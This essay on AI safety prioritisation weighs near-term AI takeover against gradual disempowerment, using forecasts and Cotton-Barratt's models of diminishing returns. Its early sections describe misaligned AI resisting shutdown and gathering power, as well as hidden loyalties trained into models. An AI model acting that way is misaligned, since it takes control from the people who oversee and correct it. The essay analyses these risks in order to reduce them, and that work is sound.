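# Near-term or slow AI catastrophes: which to work on now and which to leave to later researchers

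## What is being compared when a near-term AI threat is set against a slow one?

AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways, some of which might happen sooner than others. Some researchers think AI systems could seize control from humanity within a few years, shortly after AI takes over the work of AI research. Others worry more that machines will gradually do more of the work over decades, leaving people with little say over how the world runs. People who want to lower these risks have limited time or money to divide between dangers that may be close but unlikely and dangers that look more likely but further off. They could also leave some of the work to later researchers, or to AI systems that can do research themselves.

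In this debate, a catastrophe means human extinction or a lasting loss of human control over the future. A *near-term threat* is a route to such an outcome that people would have to confront within a few years. A *slow threat* builds up over years or decades without one decisive event. A threat can be both, because people might have to confront a slow threat within a few years.

### Three routes to catastrophe

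The best-known route is an *AI takeover*, in which AI systems seize control against humanity's wishes. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from a non-profit that gives career advice, explains how this could happen without anyone intending it. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting trillions of numbers until its behaviour looks right, rather than by writing goals into it, and more than one underlying goal could produce that behaviour. Researchers call a system *misaligned* when it pursues goals its developers did not intend. A system pursuing almost any long-term goal will do better if it stays switched on and controls more resources, so training for success at long tasks may also produce systems that resist shutdown and gather power. If AI speeds up AI research enough, systems could go from safe to dangerous in a couple of months, according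 to the guide.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also gave a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability at nearly every mental task) powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year, as the podcast host Patel reported (2026, *Paul Christiano*). It makes sense that the second figure is higher, since a system able to overthrow a government might never try.

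People could also use AI to seize power. Dictators today need the loyalty of many soldiers, but 80,000 Hours points out that a military run mainly by AI could in theory answer to a single person. If AI began to accelerate its own development, a company or country might turn a six-month lead over its rivals into the equivalent of a six-year lead. Someone could also train a hidden loyalty into a system that other people rely on. Better alignment does not remove this danger and may make it worse, because a would-be dictator wants an AI that obeys.

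The usual example of a slow threat is *gradual disempowerment*, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them. This happens because firms and armies that keep people in charge fall behind those that do not, and it requires no AI rebellion or plot. 80,000 Hours calls the name a bit of a misnomer because the process could happen pretty fast.

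### When a threat starts, how fast it moves and when it is too late

"Near-term" and "long-term" have been slippery labels for years. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, looked at how researchers in AI ethics and policy used them and found that a single author might define one label by the calendar and the other by technology. A 2017 career guide by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, for instance, described near-term issues as those society is "grappling with today" and long-term issues as those that arise, or grow much larger, once AI is far more advanced. Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four dimensions that the labels run together:

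- *capabilities*: whether the concern is with current AI systems or much more advanced ones
- *impacts*: whether the effects on society are immediate or lie far in the future
- *certainty*: whether people understand the issue fairly well or must speculate
- *extremity*: whether the work covers harms of every size or concentrates on the very largest

Each dimension is a spectrum. Capabilities and impacts concern time, while certainty and extremity have more to do with why a researcher picks a problem.

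Mixing them up leads people to argue past each other. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of Oren Etzioni, who answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon, although Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon. The split into two camps also encouraged researchers to neglect whatever fell between them, such as the lasting effects of AI systems already in use. The features that defined each cluster also no longer always go together. In 2020, far more capable AI belonged almost by definition to the long term, but Christiano's estimate is about very advanced AI causing a speculative and extreme outcome next year.

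But the four dimensions leave out the last date on which work can still help, which is the most useful date for someone deciding what to work on. It is better to ask when a threat begins, how fast it unfolds, and when it reaches its *point of no return*, the date after which nobody can avert the catastrophe. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues that plans should be based on this last date, and that it may come years before AI is visibly in charge. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord making the same point about climate change, where the effects lag so far behind the causes that the time to act can come long before the disaster.

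A slow threat can have an early point of no return. Suppose companies and ministries start handing decisions to AI in 2027, the change takes 25 years, and most people notice serious harm only around 2050. By 2031, however, so many firms, pension funds and treasuries depend on income from AI that no legislature can pass a law to limit it. From the end of 2026, that leaves about four years for useful work on a problem whose harm is more than two decades away. A sudden takeover in 2040 that lasts a week would leave roughly three times as long to prepare. In one of Kokotajlo's cases, which follows the same pattern, fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy, their abilities improve faster than the methods for making them safe, and the money they bring in creates too much opposition to any slowdown.

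The date can be hard to fix because influence may decline over several years, as Kokotajlo concedes, and nobody may notice when it is gone. The date also depends on who is acting and with what means. A five-year academic project can be too late for a threat that a government could still stop by closing data centres, so two people may reasonably give different dates for the same threat.

### Timelines and takeoff speed

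Much of the argument about early threats is about *timelines*, estimates of how long it will be until AI reaches some stated milestone. One common milestone is *transformative AI*, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. Every estimate needs to state its milestone, because a forecast for one is not a forecast for another. In the newsletter essay *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) separates the time until an AI system has a particular ability from the time until it affects the physical world, until the point of no return, and until a takeover that everyone can see.

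*Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, which is a separate question from when AI reaches human level. Someone could expect human-level AI next year followed by a fifteen-year takeoff, or no human-level AI until 2045 and then a takeoff lasting months. 80,000 Hours describes a fast takeoff driven by software, in which automated researchers transform the field in about a year, and a slow one driven by the production of AI chips, which would take 10 to 20 years.

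Forecasters estimate separately when advanced AI will arrive and how quickly it will then improve. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, first estimates when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful for coding that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. The group then estimates how long it will take to get from there to expert-level AI across the board. In August 2026 the group moved its dates slightly earlier. One correction to its model, which accounted for the training needed to use software improvements, also made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, set a six-month minimum on takeoff in a quarter of his simulated futures, in case some research steps can't be sped up.

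Timelines and takeoff speed both affect what to do now. Short timelines bring every deadline closer, including those for slow threats that depend on capable AI. A fast takeoff removes the period in which people could learn from the failures of powerful but still manageable systems.

AI timelines shortened considerably during 2026. In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. In November, METR, an outside evaluator, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after examining the company's research from within. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with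 a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that an AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought such an AI would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, drew the matching conclusion about takeoff: if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The forecast depends heavily on that condition, and outsiders cannot check much of the evidence for it, since Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Other forecasters changed their estimates less. Mowshowitz puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below half. Patel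 (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the researcher Ege Erdil sees about a 20% chance that AI improves explosively and passes every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Patel also reports that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. So even a relative sceptic sees an early threat as a real possibility, though decades of further development are also possible.

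### What one more person adds

Dates alone do not say where effort does the most good. The usual tool for that question, which a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving first devised, breaks the value of extra work into three parts. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the quantitative version, with "scale" and "solvability" as its names for the first two:

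- *Importance* is the good that would come from solving the whole problem.
- *Tractability* is how much of the problem a given proportional increase in resources would solve. The customary test is to imagine doubling them.
- *Neglectedness* is how few resources the problem receives. On a neglected problem, one more person is a large proportional increase.

Multiplied together, the units cancel:

(good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra person) = good done ÷ extra person

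In a made-up example, a near-term threat has a 10% chance of causing catastrophe, 1,000 people work on it, and doubling their number would solve a tenth of the problem. Adding one person increases the workforce by 0.1%, which solves about 0.01% of the problem and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. A slow threat is twice as likely to cause catastrophe and half as tractable, but only 100 people work on it.

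| Threat | Chance of catastrophe | Share solved by doubling the workforce | People at work | Risk removed by one more person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term | 10% | 10% | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Slow, counting today's workforce | 20% | 5% | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Slow, counting a later workforce | 20% | 5% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

On today's numbers, the slow threat is the better one to work on by a factor of ten. But if 10,000 people will be working on it before its point of no return, the near-term threat is better by a factor of ten, even though the slow threat itself is the same. This assumes that a year of work now is worth the same as a year of work later, which may well be false. 80,000 Hours acknowledges the difficulty of accounting for future resources but has no general solution beyond advising people to consider where resources are heading as well as where they are now.

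Another weakness of the formula is that narrowly defined problems tend to score better than broad ones, because whoever defines them can pick out the promising part. "Takeover in the first year after AI research is automated" is narrow, while "humans gradually losing influence" covers most of economics and politics. Some of the apparent advantage of working on takeover could come from how people have defined the two problems. 80,000 Hours calls its absolute figures extremely approximate and uses the scores only to compare problems.

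### Who has to choose

Effort is hardest to divide between near-term and slow threats when a researcher is choosing a career. Training takes years, and Kokotajlo notes that plans that take a long time to produce results are a bad idea if timelines are short. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) argues that most people in AI safety who do not do technical work are pursuing plans unlikely to produce results within 6 to 12 months, and should instead try to persuade AI companies, California or the federal government to slow or pause development. But people differ enormously in what they are good at. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median, a difference large enough to outweigh the tenfold gaps in the table. An economist with a talent for studying how institutions decay may do more good working on a slow threat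 than as a mediocre lobbyist on an urgent one.

Funders have more flexibility because they can back several kinds of work at once or keep money in reserve. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Timing of existential risk mitigation* recommends a balanced portfolio across time-frames, but gives two reasons to lean towards the near term. People can target dangers better when they see them clearly, and only people alive now can act on the early risks, while others can deal with the later ones. The second reason holds only if the later risk's point of no return also comes late.

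A whole field has to decide what share of its people to put on each threat. Each extra person on a problem usually achieves less than the one before, so even a field convinced that takeover is the most urgent threat would at some point do better to send its next recruit elsewhere. Jurkovic, despite his urgency, still wants some people working on the alignment and control of early automated researchers in case superintelligence does arrive soon. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it would take too long should the crucial events come in 2027, and also if it has no fallback should they come later.

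How a person, a funder or a field should divide its effort depends on the answers to these questions:

- How likely is each threat, and how far can a low probability be offset by other advantages of working on it?
- In which scenarios would the same year of work make the most difference?
- How many people will work on each threat before its point of no return, and does their work help?
- Which work consists of steps that must follow one another, so that a larger workforce later cannot make up for a late start?
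- Will a slow threat give a warning, and will enough time remain to act on it?
- Does gradual disempowerment become irreversible before later researchers could take it up?
- Will AI systems be able to do the remaining work, and will people have good reason to trust the results?

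## How can an unlikely early threat deserve more work than a likelier later one?

An early threat leaves people less time to work on it, so it will probably receive less work in total. Each extra person may therefore make more of a difference, possibly enough to outweigh a low probability. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) quantified this argument. He compared safety work for the case where roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years with work for the case where it arrives in 20 to 70 years. Almost everyone at the time thought the later case much more likely. Cotton-Barratt nevertheless concluded that the field might be putting too little work into the early case, because if AI did come soon there would be no time to catch up.

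He wrote about one danger with two possible dates, but an appendix extends the method to any two existential risks, so it also works for comparing a near-term threat with a slow one.

### Why an extra year of work is worth less on a crowded problem

Someone could estimate the cost of giving every child a laptop, but nobody can estimate the cost of building a fusion reactor that pays for itself or of writing down exactly what humans value. In an essay on problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt suggests assuming that work on such a problem achieves nothing until the total reaches some threshold, and then solves the whole problem. His rough test for whether people know the threshold to within a factor of ten is whether any tenfold range, such as 100 to 1,000 years of work, has more than a 30% chance of containing it. If none does, it is reasonable to assume that each doubling of the total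 has the same chance of reaching the threshold.

Suppose x is the smallest amount of work that could plausibly be enough, and y is the largest. Once the total reaches z, somewhere between them:

chance of success = ln(z ÷ x) ÷ ln(y ÷ x)

where ln is the natural logarithm. One more unit of work adds the slope of this curve:

chance added by one more unit = 1 ÷ (z × ln(y ÷ x))

For example, say the threshold could be anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years. Going from 100 to 200 adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success, and so does going from 10,000 to 20,000, which takes a hundred times as much work. An extra year of work therefore adds about a hundred times as much to the chance of success when the total is 100 as when it is 10,000.

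The outcome depends on the total work done by the deadline, including all the work other people have yet to do. An extra year of work changes the outcome only if everyone else's work would have fallen just short.

Some evidence suggests that returns are logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt points out that the United States has approved new drugs at a roughly steady rate while resources for drug research grew exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. 80,000 Hours also thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, because people take the best opportunities first.

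### The direct value of early and late work

Cotton-Barratt's direct-value model multiplies three ratios:

value of work on "soon" ÷ value of work on "later" = (probability of soon ÷ probability of later) × (relevance of present work to soon ÷ relevance to later) × (total work on later ÷ total work on soon)

The last ratio has "later" on top because an extra unit of work is worth less when the total is larger. Relevance matters because people have a better idea of what will help against a threat when it is close. Toby Ord calls this effect *nearsightedness*.

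Eight researchers at the institute estimated the probability ratio after a discussion, and five estimated each of the other quantities without one. The last row below belongs to his other model.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work, soon to later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the deadline, later to soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
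| Work already done, later to soon | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra year of work was worth about three times as much on the early case. A probability ratio of 0.22 means roughly an 18% chance of "soon" against 82% for "later", leaving out worlds where AI takes even longer. The later case was about 4.5 times as likely, but the researchers expected it to receive ten times as much work, since there would be more years to do the work and a richer world to pay for it. Even without the factor of 1.5, the difference in total work outweighs the difference in probability and puts the early case ahead by 2.2 to 1.

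Cotton-Barratt left the range of uncertainty about each problem's difficulty out of this simple version. If people are unsure of one problem's difficulty over six orders of magnitude and of another's over only three, each doubling of work achieves less on the first. But including this term changes the answer by a factor of two at most.

The probability of a later threat should also be multiplied by the chance that civilisation survives long enough to face it. If there is a 10% chance that something else destroys civilisation first, a slow threat that would otherwise have a 20% probability should count as 18%.

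### When work attracts more work

The direct-value model assumes that an extra year of work doesn't affect how much work other people do. Cotton-Barratt didn't think this was accurate, so he also built a growth model at the opposite extreme, in which each field grows exponentially because of the work and attention it has already received. If someone adds 1% to all the work ever done on a problem, the total stays 1% higher from then on, however large the field becomes.

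Suppose researchers have so far put 100 years of work into the early case and 300 into the later one. One more year raises the early total by 1% and the later total by a third of 1%. If the later field then grows a hundredfold, to 30,000 years of work, that one year has turned into 100. With logarithmic returns, 1% more work adds the same chance of success to a small total as to a large one, so the length of the wait stops mattering. Only the probabilities and the amounts of past work are left:

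0.22 × 3 = 0.66

On these numbers, work on the later case is about one and a half times as valuable.

The models give different results because the contribution of a year of work changes differently in each during a long wait. In the direct-value model, the contribution stays fixed, so its share of the total shrinks as the field grows. In the growth model, the contribution grows with the field. Training students may have something like the growth effect, but testing a safety method on an AI system that its developer will retire next year probably has only direct value.

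Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. He noted that the growth model favours work on the later case because it assumes that the field grows exponentially until the deadline and that past work drives this growth. If most people join because they see AI improving, they would have joined without the earlier work, and the direct-value model is more accurate. A head start also disappears if the field eventually levels off at the size its funders will support. He concluded that work on the later case should concentrate on attracting more people and attention.

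### How much the answer depends on the inputs

The researchers' estimates varied enough to favour either case. In the direct-value model, multiplying the lowest estimates gives 0.17 × 0.5 × 1.4, or about 0.12, which makes work on the later case about eight times as valuable. Multiplying the highest gives 1.7 × 3 × 30 = 153, which makes work on the early case 153 times as valuable. The growth model's results range from 0.17 to 17. Probably nobody held all the lowest or all the highest views, but Cotton-Barratt warned that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the answer. The researchers disagreed most about how much work each case would receive, with the highest estimate about 21 times the lowest. Since hardly anyone had tried to estimate these quantities before, he thought it might be easy to do better.

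He was still willing to say that neither case was better than the other by several orders of magnitude. If so, an unusually good opportunity in one will often be better than a typical opportunity in the other, whichever case is better on average.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. Suppose the value of an extra unit of work is proportional to x to the power −a, where x is the total work by the deadline. Logarithmic returns correspond to a = 1. With the institute's medians, the direct-value ratio becomes 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 to the power a, so the early case has the higher direct value only if a is more than about 0.48.

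| a | How returns behave | Value of work on soon ÷ value on later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every year of work is worth the same | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | Progress rises with the square root of total work | 1.04 |
| 1 | Progress rises with the logarithm of total work | 3.3 |
| 1.5 | Returns diminish faster than that | 10.4 |

Square-root returns are a realistic possibility. Cotton-Barratt cites a paper in which Roland Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors. The relationship was logarithmic in mature fields but followed a square root in new ones. AI safety was a very new field in 2015, and square-root returns would have reduced the early case's threefold advantage to about 4%. But counting first-rate contributors may not be a good way to measure progress.

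Cotton-Barratt also simulated a field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, with people working on all of them at once. Under logarithmic returns, the value of extra work would halve as the total rose from 1,000 to 2,000 units. In the simulation it fell by a factor of about 1.4, which corresponds to an a of 0.49. When he doubled the number of problems, the factor rose to 1.9, close to the logarithmic factor of 2. The decline was slower with 100 problems because researchers ran out of problems and crowded onto those that remained. He was sceptical that this happens much in reality, because researchers in growing fields usually find more questions.

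Returns could also diminish faster than logarithmically. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* considers researchers who can tell promising lines of inquiry from unpromising ones. If the promise of those lines varies over many orders of magnitude, the best few contain most of the value, and further research can add only a limited amount. This would strengthen the case for early work. The logarithm seems a fair default for a field already under way, but in a very young field the figure of 3.3 overstates the case for early work.

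### A 2% threat against a 20% threat

In an invented example, people have a 2% chance of facing an AI takeover within three years and a 20% chance of facing a slow loss of control over the following decades. Either threat, if it arises, will cause a catastrophe unless someone has solved the problem in time, and the two catastrophes would be equally bad. Work done now is equally relevant to both. Under the direct-value model, which threat deserves more work now depends only on how much work the slow threat will eventually receive compared with the near-term one.

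| Total work on the slow threat ÷ total on the near-term threat | Value of near-term work ÷ value of slow work, logarithmic returns | The same, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 |

With logarithmic returns, the near-term threat deserves more work now only if the slow one will eventually receive more than ten times as much work as the near-term one. If present work is 1.5 times as relevant to the near-term threat, about seven times as much is enough. With square-root returns and equal relevance, the slow threat must eventually receive more than a hundred times as much. In the growth model, future work doesn't affect the comparison, and the slow threat must already have received more than ten times as much work as the near-term one.

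People will rarely know how much work a slow threat will receive, and averaging their guesses gives the wrong answer. Suppose the near-term threat will get 2,000 researcher-years, while the slow threat is equally likely to get 99,000 or 1,000. The average for the slow threat is 50,000, or 25 times as much, so going by the table, an extra year on the near-term threat appears 2.5 times as valuable. But the value of an extra year depends on one divided by the total, so that is the quantity to average, as Cotton-Barratt points out. Doing so gives the same result as if the slow threat were certain to receive 1,980 researcher-years, which makes an extra year on it about ten times as valuable as one on the near-term threat.

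Even if the chance of only 1,000 years were 10%, the slow threat would still be ahead by about two to one. So anyone who plans to leave a slow threat to later researchers should be quite confident that those researchers will work on it.

### Problems with a minimum size

The rule that value falls as one over the total is least reliable when almost nobody is working on a problem, which is also when it makes the problem look best. Some projects achieve very little until they reach a certain size. Another Effective Altruism Forum essay, *concave and convex altruism*, gives the example of an underground gold deposit. Miners first have to dig down to the gold, then they can take the parts that are easy to reach, and after that extraction gets harder. Because the first hours of digging produce no gold, someone who considers only what the next hour would produce will never start.

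The essay suggests that people facing such projects should coordinate and concentrate on a few. Ten donors might each be willing to support any of ten projects, as long as the other nine choose the same one. *A cause can be too neglected* makes the related point that a comparison should account for how much someone is prepared to put in. A funder who can pay for a whole project should judge it differently from someone who can spare only an afternoon.

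This objection is more serious for a near-term threat than for a slow one, because a new field may not have time to reach a useful size. But it isn't a reason to avoid neglected problems in general. 80,000 Hours thinks increasing returns are more likely inside an organisation than across a whole problem, and Cotton-Barratt suspected that the first work in a new field could be worth even more than the logarithmic rule implies. The objection is strongest against individual projects with large set-up costs.

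People also sometimes know roughly how difficult a problem is, and they should take that into account. Suppose preventing a takeover requires a way to inspect every large data centre, and building the inspection system will take at least 1,000 researcher-years. If only 400 are available before the deadline, one more won't help, however neglected the problem is. Knowing the difficulty can also count against working on a slow threat. If a reliable solution exists but takes a lot of work, and later researchers are certain to do that work, starting now may only produce the solution sooner.

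But people can easily be too sure of how difficult a problem is. *beware point estimates of problem difficulty* describes a common argument, especially about AI alignment, that the world is not quite on track to solve a problem and a focused effort would make the difference. Suppose the rest of the world will do 900 years of work, a new group can add 200, and the best guess is that the problem needs 1,000. If that guess were certain, the group's work would turn certain failure into certain success. If the true figure could be anywhere from 10 to 100,000, with every doubling equally likely, the group would add only about two percentage points to the chance of success. The effort may still be worth making, since two percentage points off the risk of extinction is a lot, but the group should expect that its work probably won't determine whether the problem is solved.

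### Work that helps with both threats

Cotton-Barratt's models treat the two bodies of work as separate, but some work is useful in both cases. Suppose a share t of the value of work on the slow threat also comes from doing near-term work, and a share u of the value of near-term work also comes from doing slow work. The near-term work is then the better choice whenever

value of near-term work ÷ value of slow work > (1 − t) ÷ (1 − u)

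where the values on the left count only each kind of work's effect on its own threat. If t is 70% and u is 30%, near-term work wins even when it is only 0.43 times as valuable on its own terms. In the example above, the slow threat would then need to receive just over four times as much work, instead of ten.

A contributor to *broad timelines*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion about planning under uncertainty, expects work focused on short timelines to transfer pretty well to longer ones, and work focused on long timelines to usually transfer less well to shorter ones. That seems plausible when the danger is the same and only the date differs. For example, a method for detecting a scheming AI in 2027 could be a starting point for detecting one in 2040.

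Solving alignment might help prevent an AI takeover but do little to prevent gradual disempowerment, because firms could still replace their staff with perfectly obedient AI, leaving people less in charge of the economy. Work on institutions that can slow AI development when necessary could help with both threats, but the institutions would need to be ready in time for the near-term threat and last long enough to address the slow one.

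### Probabilities too small to estimate

The value of working on the near-term threat is proportional to its probability, and small probabilities are hard to estimate. If the 2% in the example could be anything from 0.5% to 5%, the slow threat would need to receive between 4 and 40 times as much work for the near-term threat to deserve priority. That range covers most of the estimates Cotton-Barratt's colleagues gave for how much more work the later case would receive.

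The method can produce silly results when probabilities are much smaller. For example, a threat with a 1 in 100,000 chance of arising might receive one researcher-year in total, while a threat with a 20% chance receives 10,000. The first threat is 20,000 times less likely, yet the formula makes an extra year of work on it half as valuable as an extra year on the second. Nobody can tell a 1 in 100,000 chance from a 1 in 10 million chance by thinking about AI, so the apparent closeness of the two values means very little.

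As a partial safeguard, 80,000 Hours sensibly assumes that at least $1 million goes towards any problem unless a thorough search shows otherwise. Its scoring table treats $1 million a year as equivalent to about ten full-time staff. This assumption limits how neglected a threat can look because of a narrow definition, but it doesn't help estimate the threat's probability. The method is most useful for threats like a takeover in the next few years, where people can at least argue about the probability using evidence.

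### Which of the 2015 inputs are out of date

The probability of early arrival has changed most. Cotton-Barratt used 1% as an illustrative chance that AI would come soon, and his colleagues' median ratio implied about 18%. More than half of his 20-year period has now passed. In November 2026, Croxton reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, an article for the defence news site Defense One, that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as the following year.

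Even people with longer timelines now give the early case much more weight. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition required AI to outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. Assuming it does happen, the median forecast was a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

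Drawing straight lines between those dates puts about 41% of the probability in the 20 years from 2026 and about 56% in the 50 years after that. The ratio is therefore about 0.73, compared with 0.22 in 2015. If nothing else had changed, the early case would now come out ahead by 11 to 1 in the direct-value model and by about 2.2 to 1 in the growth model. In the growth model, the early case comes out ahead only when the probability ratio is above one third.

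The panel may also have been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little and superforecasters had done worse. The panel answered in April and May, months before METR's report led Lifland and colleagues to bring their forecasts forward to 2027. But forecasters have changed direction before. Among the well-known forecasters FutureSearch tracked, several moved their dates later between 2025 and 2026, then everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

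The 20-year cut-off is also out of date. Cotton-Barratt called it somewhat arbitrary and placed it where he thought the best strategies would diverge. Today, 2029 might be a more useful dividing line for someone deciding whether to spend several years in training. Ege Erdil's 20% chance of explosive progress before then gives a ratio of 0.25, assuming it otherwise happens later. So a relative sceptic now gives the next two years roughly the same odds as the institute's researchers gave the next twenty. Kokotajlo's estimate of more than 50% gives a ratio above 1, which makes the early scenario the likelier one, so its neglect no longer has to make up for a lower probability.

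These are probabilities that AI will arrive, though, and comparing a takeover with gradual disempowerment requires the probability of each catastrophe. Early arrival makes an early takeover more likely, but it also leaves less time to work on slow threats that depend on capable AI, so an extra year of work on those becomes more valuable too.

The estimates of work are probably wrong by now, though it is harder to tell whether they are too high or too low. The median of ten for future work dates from a time when people expected human researchers to do nearly all of it. If AI systems can do useful safety research, the total depends less on the number of years before the deadline than on how much of that research people can get and trust in time. A lot of work could then get done in the last few months before a near-term threat, or during the decades available for a slow one.

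The ratio for past work, whose median was three, may even have reversed. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt suspected that people avoided early scenarios because they would look silly if AI failed to arrive on schedule. They have much less reason to fear that now. If researchers have since done twice as much work on early scenarios as on late ones, the growth model gives 0.73 × 0.5, or about 0.37, which again favours late work despite the shorter timelines. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions whether the same effort still does more good in early scenarios.

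## Do early scenarios still offer the most leverage?

An early AI scenario may deserve more work than its probability suggests, because few people will have the chance to work on it. But the good this work does also depends on what happens after people avert the danger, which Cotton-Barratt's model left out. In January 2026 Forethought, a research group that studies how society could handle the arrival of very capable AI, tried to include what happens afterward. It compared scenarios by their *leverage*, meaning the good a given effort would do if the scenario happened. To decide what to work on, a person multiplies each scenario's leverage by its probability.

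The group accepts that early scenarios are more neglected and carry a higher risk of takeover. But if AI comes soon, people will have less money, fewer trained researchers and a poorer understanding of the problem. They could avoid a takeover and still end up with a bad future.

### What an averted takeover is worth

Forethought pictures the value of the future as the area of a rectangle:

expected value = chance of avoiding takeover × value of the future if people avoid it

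Reducing the risk of AI takeover adds more expected value when the future without takeover would be better. Suppose people have an 80% chance of avoiding takeover, and the future that follows would on average be worth 50 out of a possible 100. Reducing the risk by one percentage point adds 0.5 to the expected value. If the future would be worth only 20, the same reduction adds 0.2. Similarly, work that improves the future adds more when takeover is less likely. With an 80% chance of avoiding takeover, raising the future's value by one point adds 0.8.

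A slow threat deserves less work if something else will probably destroy civilisation first. The rectangle also discounts work on early takeover, because averting one achieves less if a slow catastrophe follows.

In an invented case, a takeover threat has a 2% chance of ruining the future and a slow threat has a 20% chance. Cutting the takeover risk by one percentage point adds 0.8 points to the chance of getting through both, while cutting the slow risk by one point adds 0.98. With logarithmic returns, the slow threat would then have to receive about twelve times as much work as the takeover threat, rather than ten, before the takeover threat deserved priority. This correction is small, but it becomes large if the slow threat has a 60% chance of ruining the future, because cutting the takeover risk by one point then adds only 0.4 points.

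### The estimates for 2027, 2035 and 2045

Forethought compared scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, the world is much like today's, with no binding international agreement on advanced AI, and an American company very likely does so first. In the 2035 scenario, AI has been spreading through society for a decade, and a Chinese project has a substantial chance of leading. In the 2045 scenario, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead.

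Mia and Will, who wrote the note, each estimated how good the future would be in these scenarios if people avoided takeover. To keep the calculation simple, they assumed that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best possible one, and that reaching such a future requires avoiding four kinds of failure. Each percentage below assumes success in the rows above it.

| Chance of success, given no takeover | Mia 2027 | Mia 2035 | Mia 2045 | Will 2027 | Will 2035 | Will 2045 |
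|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or engineered pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values hold power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| People reflect well on their values and bargain well with each other | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
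| Product of the four | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Forethought printed 0.14 as the product of Mia's four percentages for 2045, but they multiply to about 0.157. With that correction, by Mia's estimates, a future after AI arrives in 2035 is worth about 1.75 times as much as one after AI arrives in 2045, instead of the printed 1.93. Will's estimates give a ratio of about 1.6.

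The 2035 future is worth about 1.3 times as much as the 2027 future on Mia's estimates, and 1.6 times as much on Will's. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.6 points in the 2027 scenario.

Much of the peak in the middle arises because a later takeoff lowers the risk of a coup in the United States but raises the risk that China gains a decisive lead. An early takeoff would probably be fast, since the quickest ways for AI to improve itself, such as writing better software, are likely to be the first that AI automates. A fast takeoff gives one company or faction a better chance to seize power. If the United States gains a decisive lead, Mia puts the risk of a coup at 22% in 2027, 10% in 2035 and 7% in 2045. Mia's estimate of the chance that China gains such a lead rises from 10% to 30% and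 then 50% over the same dates. If China does, Mia puts the risk of extreme concentration of power at about 50%. Combining these estimates gives a total risk of roughly 24%, 20% and 27%.

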